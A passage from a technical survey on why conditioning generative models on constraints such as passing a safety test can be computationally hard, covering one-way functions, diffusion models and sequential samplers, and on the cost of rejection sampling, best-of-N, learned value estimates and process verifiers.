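
These results concern the worst case, and ordinary text has no difficult formula built into it, so a developer could accept them all and carry on as before. Answering this objection requires a model for which a randomly chosen condition is almost always hard, and one-way functions can be used to build such a model.

### Hard conditions drawn at random

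Let f be a one-way function on n-bit strings. A model generates a uniformly random n-bit string s, computes f(s), and outputs both. Both steps are fast. Suppose we run the model once, keep only the second half of its output, y, and then condition the model on its second half being y. The conditional distribution covers only strings that f maps to y, so a single sample gives us such a string. Because y came from a random s, every fast algorithm almost always fails to find one.

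A fast sampler must do badly on nearly every y, even if it only has to approximate the conditional distribution. If it came within total variation distance 1/3 of that distribution for just one y in a hundred, it would invert f with probability at least 0.01 × 2/3, or about 0.7%. But a fast algorithm can invert a one-way function with only negligible probability.

These hard cases are also easy to produce, and whoever runs the model to get y already knows the answer s. The SAT argument, by contrast, shows only that hard formulas exist if P ≠ NP, and nobody knows how to turn that fact into a procedure for generating them with their solutions.

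The order of the two halves determines whether the difficulty lies in conditioning the model or in building it. If the model writes f(s) before s, conditioning on f(s) = y is prefix conditioning, which takes an autoregressive model no extra computation. Anyone could then invert f by prompting the model with y. Because f is hard to invert, no efficient autoregressive model of these strings exists. An ordinary program can still produce them easily by drawing s, computing f(s), and printing f(s) before s.

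A simple example is a document of the form "The prime factors of 10403 are 101 and 103", but with much larger numbers. A program can easily generate such documents by picking two random primes and multiplying them. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that an autoregressive model has to write the number before its factors, so if factoring is hard, the model will fail to complete such prompts once the numbers are large enough. Arnon and colleagues credit the same observation to Wu in 2023.

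Cao and Vempala's main theorem is compatible with this because it allows the network to compute for exponentially long before each answer. They prove that training a recurrent network of suitable size to predict the next token makes its next k tokens nearly indistinguishable from real text to any checker of bounded size. Checking a factorisation takes one multiplication, so a network that passed every such check would have to factor. The network's size is polynomial in k, but the running time the theorem allows contains the factor (k·2^k)^O(k/ε²), where ε is the checker's permitted advantage. That is enough time to try every possible factor.

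### A theorem about image models

The argument so far assumes a model designed to make conditioning hard. A hardness result for a model that a neural network could plausibly learn would be more convincing. *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024) proves such a result for diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step.

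A diffusion model represents a distribution p over images through its smoothed scores. Adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the images gives a smoothed density, and the score at a point is the gradient of the log of that density. It points in the direction in which the noisy image most quickly becomes more probable. If a polynomial-size network approximates the scores well at every noise level, the model provably generates good samples in polynomial time.

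Conditioning here means sampling images that agree with a measurement

y = Ax + η,

where x is the image written as d numbers, A is a matrix that produces m measurements from them, and η is Gaussian noise of standard deviation β. Filling in a missing part of a photograph is one example, and reconstructing an MRI scan is another. There was some reason to expect a fast method. Without smoothing, Bayes' rule gives the conditional score as a simple sum,

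∇ log p(x | y) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(y | x),

and both terms are easy to compute. A random walk guided by this score converges to the right distribution, but it can take exponentially long, and small errors in the score can spoil it. Smoothing cures both problems for ordinary sampling, so it might have cured them for conditional sampling too.

The obvious example of hard conditioning is the uniform distribution over pairs (s, f(s)), with each bit written as +1 or −1 and a measurement that reveals the second half. Sampling from this distribution is easy, but conditioning on the measurement requires inverting f. However, a diffusion model may not be able to represent this distribution. At noise levels well above 1 and well below √d, many different pairs could have produced the same noisy point, and it is unclear whether any small network can compute the score there. The hardness might then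 come from computing the scores, in which case the example would not be evidence that conditioning is hard.

Gupta and colleagues repair this by hiding f(s) in fine detail. The first d coordinates hold s in plain form, each as a Gaussian centred at +R or −R, with R fairly large. Each remaining coordinate holds one bit of f(s) and follows a bell curve restricted to points spaced ε apart. The points are multiples of ε for a bit of +1, and are shifted by ε/2 for −1. With ε = 0.2, for example, a +1 gives values such as 0, 0.2 and 0.4, and a −1 gives 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. A measurement of 0.41 with noise of about 0.01 almost certainly came from 0.4, so the bit is +1.

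A small network can compute the scores of this distribution at every noise level. When the noise is much larger than ε, both sets of points blur into the same bell curve and the network can ignore f(s). When the noise is much smaller than R, the network can round the first d coordinates to get s and compute f(s) in the easy direction. Since R is much larger than ε, at least one of these cases always applies.

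Conditioning is still as hard as inversion. To find an s with f(s) = z, one encodes each bit of z as a point from the matching set, adds measurement noise, runs the conditional sampler on the result, and rounds the first d coordinates of the output to ±1. Gupta and colleagues prove that this procedure inverts f at least a quarter of the time if, for 90% of measurements, the sampler is accurate to within a distance of 1/10 with 90% probability. So if any one-way function exists, conditional sampling takes superpolynomial time for some distribution that a diffusion model represents well. This holds for any number of measurements m between d^0.01 and d/2.

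With a stronger assumption the bound nearly matches what rejection sampling achieves. Rejection sampling takes time

poly(d) · (c / (β√δ))^m,

where c is a constant and δ is the permitted failure probability. The noise β in the hard example is about 1/log² d, which makes this roughly 2^O(m · log log d), meaning that the exponent is at most a constant times m · log log d. If some one-way function on m bits takes 2^Ω(m) steps to invert (an exponent of at least a constant times m), then so does conditional sampling. The two exponents differ by a factor of log log d, which is only about 2.6 for an image of a million numbers. No general method can therefore improve much on drawing images until one fits.

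The theorem of Gupta and colleagues rules out a fast method that works for every distribution a diffusion model can represent, but a fast method that works for photographs or MRI scans remains possible. Nobody has suggested that photographs hide the output of a one-way function in their fine detail, and Gupta and colleagues describe the results of existing approximate methods as promising, although all of these methods fail on some inputs.

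### What can a model write one token at a time?

For language models, the corresponding question is which distributions an efficient model can produce when it writes from left to right. Arnon and colleagues answer it for what they call sequential samplers, which have one circuit for each position that reads the tokens so far, uses fresh random bits and outputs the next token. The circuits can be any of polynomial size, so the limits they prove hold for every architecture and training method. A sampler is stateless if it carries only the text from one step to the next. Language models are stateless in this sense because they can recompute their stored internal calculations from the text.

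The criterion depends on the difference between how random a text is and how random it looks. Entropy measures how random it is, in bits, so 128 fair coin flips have 128 bits of entropy. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips, and one can build such a generator from any one-way function. If it stretches 128 bits to 1,000, the longer string still has at most 128 bits of entropy, because the seed determines it. But an efficient observer who has seen the first 500 bits can't do better than guess the next one, so each of the 1,000 bits appears to add a full bit of entropy.

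Next-block pseudoentropy is the sum, over all positions, of the entropy each token seems to have to an efficient observer who knows all the earlier tokens. The gap is this sum minus the true entropy, which comes to about 872 bits for the generator. Arnon and colleagues, building on work by Vadhan and Zheng in 2012, prove that an efficient stateless sampler with small KL error exists if and only if the gap is small. For the generator's output, a model that flips coins has a KL error of about 872 bits, and no efficient stateless model can do much better.

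The criterion is exact but hard to apply to real text. A language model's average loss is the entropy of the text plus the model's KL error, and nobody knows the entropy of English. When a model can't predict the next word, its loss is the same whether the text could really continue in several ways or the earlier text determines the word but working it out takes too much computation.

A sampler with a little memory can easily produce the generator's output by drawing the seed at the start, keeping it private, and computing each bit in turn. Arnon and colleagues show that a stateless sampler can imitate one with k bits of private state, using circuits about 2^k times larger. At each step, the stateless sampler estimates which states are likely given the text so far and picks one accordingly. Ten bits of state make the circuits about a thousand times larger, which is practical, but 128 bits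 make them about 3 × 10^38 times larger. They also show that any simulation that estimates the states from independent samples needs an increase of this size in the worst case.

A model that drafts privately before it answers effectively has as much private state as fits in the draft. It can choose two primes in the draft, then write their product followed by the factors. This doesn't help if a user supplies the number, because the draft would then have to contain that number's factors.

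Changing the order of writing helps in a similar way. An insertional sampler may place each new token anywhere in the text, so it can write s and then insert f(s) in front of it. Detective writers do something like this when they choose the culprit first and plant the clues afterwards. Writing from right to left would also handle this example, but no order fixed in advance works for the output of a pseudorandom generator. Arnon and colleagues construct a pseudorandom generator whose output a stateless insertional sampler can produce, using the randomness in where the tokens go. Insertion is therefore strictly more powerful than any fixed order, if one-way functions exist.

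If one-way functions that are very hard to invert exist, then efficient stateless insertion can't produce some distributions that an ordinary program with unlimited private memory can produce easily. The example that shows this uses tokens whose length in bits grows with the length of the text. It is an open question whether a small vocabulary would be enough.

The extra power of insertional models makes conditioning harder in one respect. An insertional model can represent "a number, then its prime factors", which a left-to-right model can't, but prompting it with a number then requires factoring that number. Insertional models therefore lose the ability of left-to-right models to condition on a prefix without extra computation. Sampling s given f(s) means inverting f, whatever order the model writes in, so a better order can't make this easy when f is hard to invert.

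### If every function were easy to invert

One-way functions are the only obstacle of this kind. Arnon and colleagues cite a 1990 result of Impagliazzo and Levin showing that if every efficiently computable function were easy to invert on average, an efficient algorithm could sample any efficiently samplable distribution one token at a time.

A program g turns a string of coin flips r into a text g(r). Let h(r) be the first i tokens of that text. We can continue from a prefix u by picking r at random from the strings with h(r) = u and reading off the rest of g(r). Each continuation then has the probability that g gives it after u. Since h is efficient, an algorithm that inverts every efficient function on average would find a suitable r for most prefixes that g produces.

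An ordinary inverter might return the same r every time, but correct sampling needs a random r. Impagliazzo and Luby dealt with this in 1989 by showing that if no function is one-way, one can also find preimages that are nearly uniformly random.

The argument also works if h(r) is the last line of the text, its length, or any other feature that a program can compute quickly. So conditioning every samplable distribution on a typical value of any such feature is feasible if all efficient functions are easy to invert on average, and infeasible if one-way functions exist.

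Here, "typical" means that values are drawn with the same frequency as in the model's own output. An inverter that works on average over these values may still fail on rare ones, such as a pass on a safety test that the base model almost never passes. If one-way functions did not exist but P ≠ NP, the worst-case hardness results for such conditions would still hold, so some kinds of conditioning would remain hard.

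### Which assumptions still hold?

The results rest on quite different assumptions, and recent discoveries affect some of them more than others.

| Result | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Conditioning on a typical value of f(s) is hard | Some one-way function exists |
| "The prime factors of N are" is a hard prompt | Factoring the product of two large random primes is hard |
| Gupta and colleagues: conditioning diffusion models takes superpolynomial time | Some one-way function exists |
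| Gupta and colleagues: it takes 2^Ω(m) time | Some function on m bits takes 2^Ω(m) time to invert |
| Arnon and colleagues: the pseudoentropy criterion and the cost of removing state | Nothing |
| Arnon and colleagues: insertion is more powerful than any fixed order | Some one-way function exists |
| Arnon and colleagues: some samplable distributions are out of reach for insertion | Some one-way function is very hard to invert |
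| Impagliazzo and Levin: typical prefixes are easy to continue | Every efficient function is easy to invert on average |

Of the examples, factoring is the most open to doubt. In their joint statement of December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI did not name the schemes in which they had found weaknesses. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said the company had received a briefing and advised people to assume that the problem covers anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Anyone who can factor large numbers can break RSA, an encryption method. Prince's advice is a precaution and doesn't establish that RSA is weak. A day earlier, Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, had described social media claims that RSA was broken as false. Even a weakness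 in RSA might not yield a fast way to factor, because nobody has proved that breaking RSA requires factoring. Still, there is more reason to doubt that factoring is hard than there was a year ago.

If factoring turned out to be easy, the theory would lose an example but no theorems, because ciphers and hash functions supply candidate one-way functions that don't rely on factoring. Levin described an explicit function that is one-way if any function is. It is one-way only in a weak sense at first, but a standard construction strengthens it. Its input includes a short program, which it runs on the rest of the input, so inverting it on average would mean inverting every candidate one-way function.

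New attacks sometimes weaken individual cryptographic schemes. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a serious attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and a new attack on a shortened version of the AES cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use. A much larger collapse could also happen without affecting these theorems. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green on the possibility that we live in "Minicrypt", Russell Impagliazzo's name for a world in which one-way functions exist but public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate privately, does not.

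On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain structured problems on lattices, the grids of points on which much post-quantum cryptography rests. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, explains that it runs in quasi-polynomial time, n^polylog(n), and that theorists can no longer regard these problems as hard for quantum computers, although the algorithm is impractical. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, adds that the work does not improve the known attacks by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice schemes. The algorithm does not help a sampler running on ordinary hardware. Quasi-polynomial time also grows faster than any polynomial, so on its own the algorithm would not contradict a theorem that assumes only superpolynomial hardness.

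The strong assumption behind the 2^Ω(m) bound is now ruled out for some functions, for a reason unrelated to the December announcement. Inverting f at y amounts to solving a formula which states that f's circuit outputs y when run on s. The formula needs roughly one variable per gate, so if the number of gates is proportional to m, the number of variables is too. The algorithm in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) then solves the formula in 2^o(m) steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than m, so inverting f can't take 2^Ω(m) steps.

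This excludes every function whose output bits each depend on a bounded number of input bits. Gupta and colleagues had suggested using such functions to extend their theorem to shallow networks. The extension still works for the superpolynomial bound, but the exponential bound now needs functions with larger circuits. This changes nothing in practice yet, according to Szeider's calculation for OpenAI's version of the algorithm.

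All of this leaves the existence of one-way functions about as credible as before. Their existence implies P ≠ NP, so nobody should be more confident that they exist than that P ≠ NP. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) reports lowering his probability that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the exponential-time hypothesis was refuted, then raising it to 96% after VP ≠ VNP was proved.

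### Ordinary text and ordinary tests

One-way functions address the objection that only specially chosen instances are hard. The models and conditions can still be criticized as artificial, since nobody wants a language model conditioned on f(s) = y.

Real text contains a few problems of this sort, such as leaked passwords next to their scrambled forms, or encrypted messages followed by the originals. These passages hardly matter unless the condition selects for them and makes them common. If they make up one part in a million of the conditioned distribution, a sampler that gets all of them wrong and everything else right is within a millionth of its target in total variation.

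A user can deliberately make conditioning hard by asking for a string that a given hash function (a standard candidate for a one-way function) maps to y. Conditioning on a correct reply then requires inverting the hash function. Conditioning on a harmless reply usually does not, because a refusal is also harmless. Suppose the base model refuses such a request once in a thousand times and guesses the right 128-bit string with probability 2^−128, and that the test accepts only these two replies. The right string then makes up about 3 × 10^−36 of the conditioned distribution, so a program that always refuses is a nearly perfect sampler. If the test also requires helpfulness, it may reject the refusal, which would make conditioning hard again.

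Yes-or-no tests also differ from the cryptographic conditions in how many outcomes they have. The output f(s) can take an enormous number of values, and every one of them can be rare. A test with two outcomes has at least one with probability 1/2 or more, and conditioning on that one takes at most two draws on average. Conditioning on passing a single test can be hard only if the base model seldom passes it. Developers can measure how often a given base model passes a given test, at least until the rate becomes too small to estimate.

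Theory offers little guidance on whether conditioning is hard when the base model seldom passes the test. None of these theorems shows whether a natural condition, such as a long reply with no dangerous advice in it, contains an inversion problem when the base model has learned from ordinary text. In all the hard examples, an early part of the text must fit a later requirement, and there is no efficiently computable sign along the way of whether it will. A recipe that turns dangerous in its last step may give plenty of warning in its first few lines, while a computer program with a hidden flaw may give very little.

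## What does it cost to sample and discard?

Rejection sampling draws complete outputs until one passes the test. It works with any model and any test, whether or not a failure can be predicted from the early part of a text. The average number of draws depends only on Z.

### Why it takes 1/Z draws

Let x be an output that passes. The sampler returns x on draw k if the first k − 1 draws fail and draw k produces x, which has probability (1 − Z)^(k−1) · p(x). Adding these up over all k gives

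p(x) · [1 + (1 − Z) + (1 − Z)² + …] = p(x) / Z,

which is exactly p(x | G). The sampler never uses the value function V.

Each draw passes with probability Z, so the average number of draws needed is 1/Z, or about 3.8 in the toy model with Z = 0.26. The chance that N draws all fail is (1 − Z)^N, so when Z is small, a 99% chance of at least one success requires about 4.6/Z draws.

Rohatgi and colleagues tested rejection sampling on a small model that completes strings of brackets, where a completion passes if every bracket is properly closed. They chose twelve openings from which the model's completions pass between 1% and 10% of the time. Rejection sampling generated between 276 and 981 tokens, on average, for each correct 17-token completion, which is equivalent to 16 to 58 attempts.

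Choosing among the draws more cleverly can't help much. A method that draws N outputs and must return one of them fails whenever all N fail, so its total variation distance from the conditional distribution is at least (1 − Z)^N. *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* (Block and Polyanskiy, 2023) proves lower bounds for such methods with more general target distributions. This limit doesn't apply to a method that can go back to an unfinished output, but Gupta and colleagues' theorem implies that no general method improves much on rejection sampling in the worst case.

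### Conditioning is cheap when it changes little

The total variation distance between the base model and its conditioned version is 1 − Z, where Z is the probability that the base model's output passes. Only failing outputs lose probability, so the event whose probability changes most is "the output fails", which drops from 1 − Z to 0. Rejection sampling needs few samples on average when this distance is small, and many when it is close to 1.

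| Task | Z | Distance from base model | Average draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reply that passes 90% of the time | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| The toy model | 0.26 | 0.74 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 steps, each acceptable with probability 0.999 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 steps, each acceptable with probability 0.99 | 4.3 × 10^−5 | 0.99996 | 23,000 |

The last two rows assume that steps fail independently. If all the failures happened in the same 1% of attempts, a model with a 1% failure rate per step would have Z = 0.99, and conditioning would require almost no extra sampling. So the average failure rate per step doesn't determine how much sampling is needed to condition a long task.

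In the last row, 23,000 full attempts take about 23 million steps. Stopping each attempt at its first bad step reduces this to about 2.3 million. Redoing each bad step immediately reduces it to about 1,010. The result still has the right distribution because every acceptable step leaves the same chance of finishing well. In most tasks, some acceptable steps leave a better chance than others, and the sampler would need V to correct for this.

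### The coverage coefficient

The sequence-level coverage coefficient extends this analysis to the soft version of conditioning. For a target distribution p*, it is the largest factor by which the target raises the probability of any complete output:

C_seq = max p*(x) / p(x),

where the maximum runs over all outputs x. Hard conditioning multiplies the probability of every passing output by 1/Z, so C_seq = 1/Z.

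For the tilted distribution, let r_max be the highest reward of any output. The sampler accepts a draw x with probability exp((r(x) − r_max)/β), so it always accepts outputs with the highest reward and accepts others less often. The accepted outputs have probabilities proportional to p(x) · exp(r(x)/β), as they should. The average acceptance probability is Z_β / exp(r_max/β), so the average number of draws is

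exp(r_max/β) / Z_β.

The number of draws needed is again C_seq, because tilting raises the probability of the highest-reward outputs most. With a reward of 1 for safe outputs and 0 for unsafe ones, the toy model needs 1.9 draws at β = 1 and 3.8 at β = 0.2. Other models with rewards between 0 and 1 can need as many as exp(1/β) draws, which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

When r_max is unknown, the sampler has to use an estimate. If the estimate is too high by u, sampling takes exp(u/β) times as many draws. If it is too low, the sampler accepts every output above the estimate with probability 1, so the best outputs come up too rarely.

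C_seq can be large even if the target barely changes any single step. In the table's last row, conditioning raises the probability of each acceptable step by a factor of 1/0.99, but over 1,000 steps these factors multiply to about 23,000. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that an algorithm that can evaluate rewards only on finished outputs needs a number of evaluations proportional to C_seq in the worst case.

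### Best-of-N

Rejection sampling has no fixed time limit, so developers often use best-of-N, which draws N outputs and returns the one with the highest reward. With a yes-or-no test and random tie-breaking, this is equivalent to rejection sampling stopped after at most N draws. If any of the N outputs passes, best-of-N returns an exact sample from p(x | G), and otherwise it returns a failing output. Its distance from the conditional distribution is therefore the probability that all N outputs fail, (1 − Z)^N, and no rule that picks one of N draws can make it smaller. This distance is about 5% at N = 10 in the toy model, but still 96% at N = 1,000 in the 1,000-step task.

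With graded rewards, best-of-N moves the model away from its base by a KL divergence of at most

log N − (N − 1)/N.

To derive this, suppose that all rewards differ and each output is very improbable. Let an output's rank u be the probability that a base-model draw has a reward no higher than that output's. Ranks of base-model draws are then spread evenly between 0 and 1. Best-of-N keeps the highest of N ranks, which multiplies the probability of an output at rank u by N · u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average of this factor's logarithm, log N + (N − 1) · log u, under best-of-N, where log u averages −1/N.

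Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers had taken to be exact, is only an upper bound. In their example, the model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-N can at most return the better one every time, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is nearly exact if rewards are distinct and the same output seldom comes up twice in N draws. With a yes-or-no test, the divergence never exceeds log(1/Z).

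Best-of-N generally differs from sampling the tilted distribution because it uses only the order of the rewards, while tilting uses their sizes. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Verdun et al., 2025) shows the difference with a three-output model. The table compares best-of-10 with the tilted distribution that has the same average reward, 0.42.

| Reward | Base model | Best-of-10 | Tilted (β = 0.27) |
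|---|---|---|---|
| 0.016 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| 0.164 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| 0.820 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

Best-of-10 almost never returns the most common output, even though the next output up in reward is only slightly better. Its KL divergence from the base model is 1.23, compared with 0.76 for the tilted distribution with the same reward, so it changes the model more than necessary. It also saves no computation here, since rejection sampling from the tilted distribution takes 9.4 draws on average.

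The two methods agree exactly if exp(r/β) is proportional to u^(N−1). Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that for single outputs with distinct rewards this happens only when the probability of a reward below l is exp((l − b)/(β(N − 1))), where b is the highest reward. A real reward model is unlikely to have exactly this distribution. They also prove that if each token depends on a bounded number of earlier ones and rewards add up along the text, the KL divergence per token between the two methods approaches zero as the text gets longer. This requires N to grow exponentially with length, reaching about 22,000 draws for a 1,000-token text at a KL budget of 0.01 per token.

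Verdun and colleagues propose soft best-of-N, which picks one of the N draws at random with probability proportional to exp(r/β). For rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that the KL divergence from the tilted distribution to this method's distribution is at most sinh²(1/(2β))/N, where sinh is the hyperbolic sine. To guarantee a divergence below 0.01 with this bound, N must be 28 at β = 1 and about 550,000 at β = 0.1, so this guarantee too requires many draws when the tilting is strong.

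All of this assumes the reward is correct. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that with an imperfect reward, best-of-N can get worse as N grows.

### Learned acceptance probabilities

A sampler that has an estimate of V can also reject individual steps. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to estimate v, the logarithm of V, for unfinished outputs. It starts from a sampler that proposes each step from the base model and accepts it with probability exp(v − B), where rewards divided by β lie between −B and B. If the estimates are right, this sampler draws exactly from the tilted distribution, but it can take up to e^(2B) proposals per step.

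Most of that computation comes from comparing every step with the best conceivable outcome. Suppose B = 3 and the sampler has reached a mediocre draft, from which the next step leads to v = −2 or v = −1.5 with equal probability. It accepts these with probabilities of 0.7% and 1.1%, so it needs about 112 proposals on average. If it used −1.5 in place of B, the acceptance probabilities would be 61% and 100%, and the step would take about 1.2 proposals. The distribution would stay the same because it depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities.

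A learnable Chernoff baseline is a trained function that supplies such a threshold for each unfinished output. It introduces an error when a proposal's v exceeds the threshold, because an acceptance probability can't go above 1. A step with v = −0.5 should be accepted 2.7 times as often as one with v = −1.5, but if both values exceed the threshold, the sampler accepts both steps every time. The user sets a limit δ on how often proposals may exceed the threshold. The training procedure then uses the Chernoff bound, a standard upper bound on the probability of unusually large values, to set the threshold high enough to meet that limit.

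Madhow and colleagues prove that the total variation distance between this sampler and the slower one is at most the sum, over all steps, of

2δ/(1 − c)² · exp(2σ·√(2 log(1/δ))),

leaving aside errors from limited training data. Here σ measures how much v varies between proposals for the same step, and c is the largest share of proposals that can exceed the threshold from any unfinished output. For 1,000 steps with σ = 0.1, c = 1/2 and δ = 10^−6, the distance is at most 0.023, and the sampler needs at most about 11 proposals per step on average.

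These figures don't include errors in the estimates of v. According to a separate bound, such errors add at most e^(2B)/2 times the square root of their summed mean squares. This multiplier is about 27 at B = 2 and 11,000 at B = 5, so for strong tilting the bound is too loose to be useful unless the estimates are extremely accurate.

One experiment used LLaDA-8B, a language model that starts from fully masked text and fills it in over several steps. It had to write a three-sentence story whose sentences begin with A, B and C, with a reward of 1/3 for each correct letter.

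| Method | Stories with all three letters right | Cost relative to one unguided story |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 52% | 1 |
| Best-of-2 | 75% | 2 |
| Step-by-step rejection, β = 0.1 | 83% | 12.6 |
| Learned baselines, β = 0.1 | 82% | 1.6 |

The baselines reduced the computation needed for step-by-step rejection by 87%, and by 25% at the milder setting of β = 0.5. However, this task is easy enough for the simplest method, which is to draw whole stories until one passes. Since 52% of unguided stories are already right, this takes 1.9 attempts on average, and every story it returns is right.

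The savings matter more when success is rare. In another experiment, a diffusion model generated points in the plane, with a reward of 1 in a region that it reaches about once in a thousand draws. At β = 0.2, step-by-step rejection took as much computation as 69 unguided samples and the baselines took only 5.5, while best-of-N needed about 40 draws for similar results. But errors in the estimates of v kept both step-by-step methods from matching the true tilted distribution, which puts 14% of its points in the region. The baselines put roughly 5% there, about as many as best-of-45.

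Madhow and colleagues came close to the target distribution by running a looser version of their sampler three times and keeping the best result, which took as much computation in total as 10 unguided samples. Rejection sampling on whole outputs would need about 127 draws for each exact sample from the target. But training the value network took 70,000 draws, enough for about 550 exact samples by rejection, so the method saves computation only if one needs many samples.

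## How much does a judge of unfinished outputs help?

Rejection sampling tests only finished outputs, so it completes every failing text, even when the first token already guarantees failure. A process verifier is a program that judges unfinished outputs, and a sampler that uses one can abandon or revise a text before finishing it.

### An exponential saving

Botta and colleagues give lower bounds for samplers without a process verifier, and they use a simple example to measure how much a verifier reduces the number of model calls. The base model writes D independent fair bits, and only the string of D zeros passes. Each attempt takes D calls to the model and passes with probability 2^−D, so rejection sampling needs D · 2^D calls on average.

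A perfect yes-or-no process verifier accepts a prefix exactly when some continuation of it passes. With this verifier, the sampler proposes one bit at a time and keeps it only if the verifier accepts the longer prefix. Each position takes two proposals on average, so the string takes 2D calls on average. For D = 20, that is 40 calls, compared with about 21 million without the verifier.

The verifier helps with any test, because it lets a sampler avoid dead ends by staying on prefixes that have a passing continuation. The sampler can check every possible next token, which takes at most D checks for each token in the vocabulary. This guarantees a passing output, but it doesn't make passing outputs come up in the right proportions.

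Botta and colleagues prove this with another test on fair bits, one that only the all-1s string fails. With D = 3, seven strings pass, and each should come up with probability 1/7. The verifier accepts every prefix until the last bit, which it forces to be 0 if the first two bits are 11. The string 110 therefore comes up with probability 1/4, and each of the other six with probability 1/8.

The distortion in this example shrinks as D grows, but it can be severe with other tests. Suppose a string of 11 bits passes if it begins with 1 or consists entirely of zeros. Of the 1,025 passing strings, only one begins with 0. A sampler with the yes-or-no verifier still begins with 0 half the time, because that opening can lead to a pass, and must then write ten more zeros. Half its outputs are therefore all zeros, instead of one in 1,025.

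The exact value function V removes the distortion because it measures how likely a pass is, not just whether one is possible. To apply the next-token rule, the sampler proposes a token from the base model and accepts it with probability

V(x_≤i) / (C_step · V(x_<i)).

Here C_step is the step-level coverage coefficient, the largest factor by which conditioning raises the probability of any single token given the tokens before it. The sampler needs C_step proposals per token on average, so an output of D tokens takes C_step · D proposals. In the all-zeros example C_step is 2, while the sequence-level coefficient C_seq, which determines how much computation rejection sampling needs, is 2^D. C_step can be large if the base model rarely proposes a token that the condition requires. A sampler can avoid this problem by computing the rule for every token in the vocabulary. This doesn't work if each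 step is a sentence, because there are too many possible sentences to list.

All these savings assume that someone supplies the verifier, but building one can also be hard. Before the first token, V equals Z, which is #P-hard to compute exactly. Even a perfect yes-or-no verifier is NP-hard to build in general, because on Pachet and Roy's model the empty prefix can lead to a pass exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment.

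### Estimated values and token masking

In practice, developers work with an estimate of V, written V̂. To get one, they usually draw many outputs from the base model, cut them off at various points, and train a network to predict from each prefix whether the full output passed. V is the average result for a prefix, so predicting V gives the smallest squared error. A real network only approximates V because its data, capacity and training are limited.

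The crudest estimate needs no training. It sets V̂ to 1 until the text breaks a rule and to 0 afterwards. Using this V̂ in the next-token rule gives local constraining, which engineers often call token masking. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that this amounts to value-guided sampling with a weak value function. The function is weak because it gives the same value to a prefix that will almost certainly fail and one that will almost certainly pass, if neither has broken a rule yet.

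In *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) correct for this by recording the share of the base model's probability that the mask leaves at each step. They then weight each finished output by the product of these shares. In the earlier A/B model, the shares are 0.2 after A and 0.8 after B, and weighting the forced outputs by them restores the correct 69% to 31% split. The weights can also include the results of tests that are too slow to run on every candidate token, such as executing a piece of code.

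### Small errors add up

A trained estimate is usually much better than a mask, but small errors in it can still ruin a long output. In an example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the base model writes D letters, each *a*, *b* or *c* with equal probability, and a text passes if it contains no *c*. Conditioned on passing, each letter is equally likely to be *a* or *b*. The estimate V̂ equals V except on prefixes that end in *a*, where it is too high by a factor of 1 + ε.

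A sampler that follows V̂ then writes the letter a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε), which is about 1/2 + ε/4. Over D letters, it writes about εD/4 too many a's. The number of a's in a correct sample has a standard deviation of √D/2, so the excess is about ε√D/2 standard deviations. The total variation distance from the target therefore grows in proportion to ε√D until it approaches 1. With ε = 0.1, the distance is about 0.19 for 100 letters, 0.55 for 1,000 and 0.98 for 10,000. All of these texts pass the test, so a developer who monitored only the pass rate would not notice that the distribution was wrong.

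There is a limit to how fast such errors can grow. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) measures an estimate's Bellman error by comparing V̂ at each prefix with the average of V̂ after one more token. For the true V, these are equal. If they always agree to within a factor of 1 + ε, the distance is at most 2Dε. This bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2D), which is 0.1% for a 500-token text.

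In another example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the base model generates fair bits, and the target distribution makes each bit a 1 with probability 0.73. The estimate for each prefix is the true value of the prefix one bit shorter. This is always within a factor of 2 of the correct value, but it is the same whether the next bit is 0 or 1, so it doesn't help the sampler choose. The sampler therefore generates 1s only half the time, like the base model, and its KL divergence from the target grows by 0.12 per bit.

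This kind of late information is plausible in real text, where a bad step often becomes apparent only after the next one. A sampler that only adds tokens can't use the information, because the bad step is already in the text by then.

### A walk that can delete tokens

Rohatgi and colleagues therefore let the sampler delete its last token. Their algorithm, VGB (value-guided sampling with backtracking), moves at random among prefixes. From a prefix u, it chooses its next move with probabilities proportional to these weights:

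- deleting the last token has weight V̂(u);
- appending token a has weight p(a | u) · V̂(ua), where ua is the prefix u followed by a.

The algorithm can only append at the empty prefix and can only delete at a finished output. Before each move it flips a coin and stays where it is on heads, which keeps it from alternating forever between odd and even lengths. After a set number of moves, it returns its current text if that text is complete and otherwise starts again.

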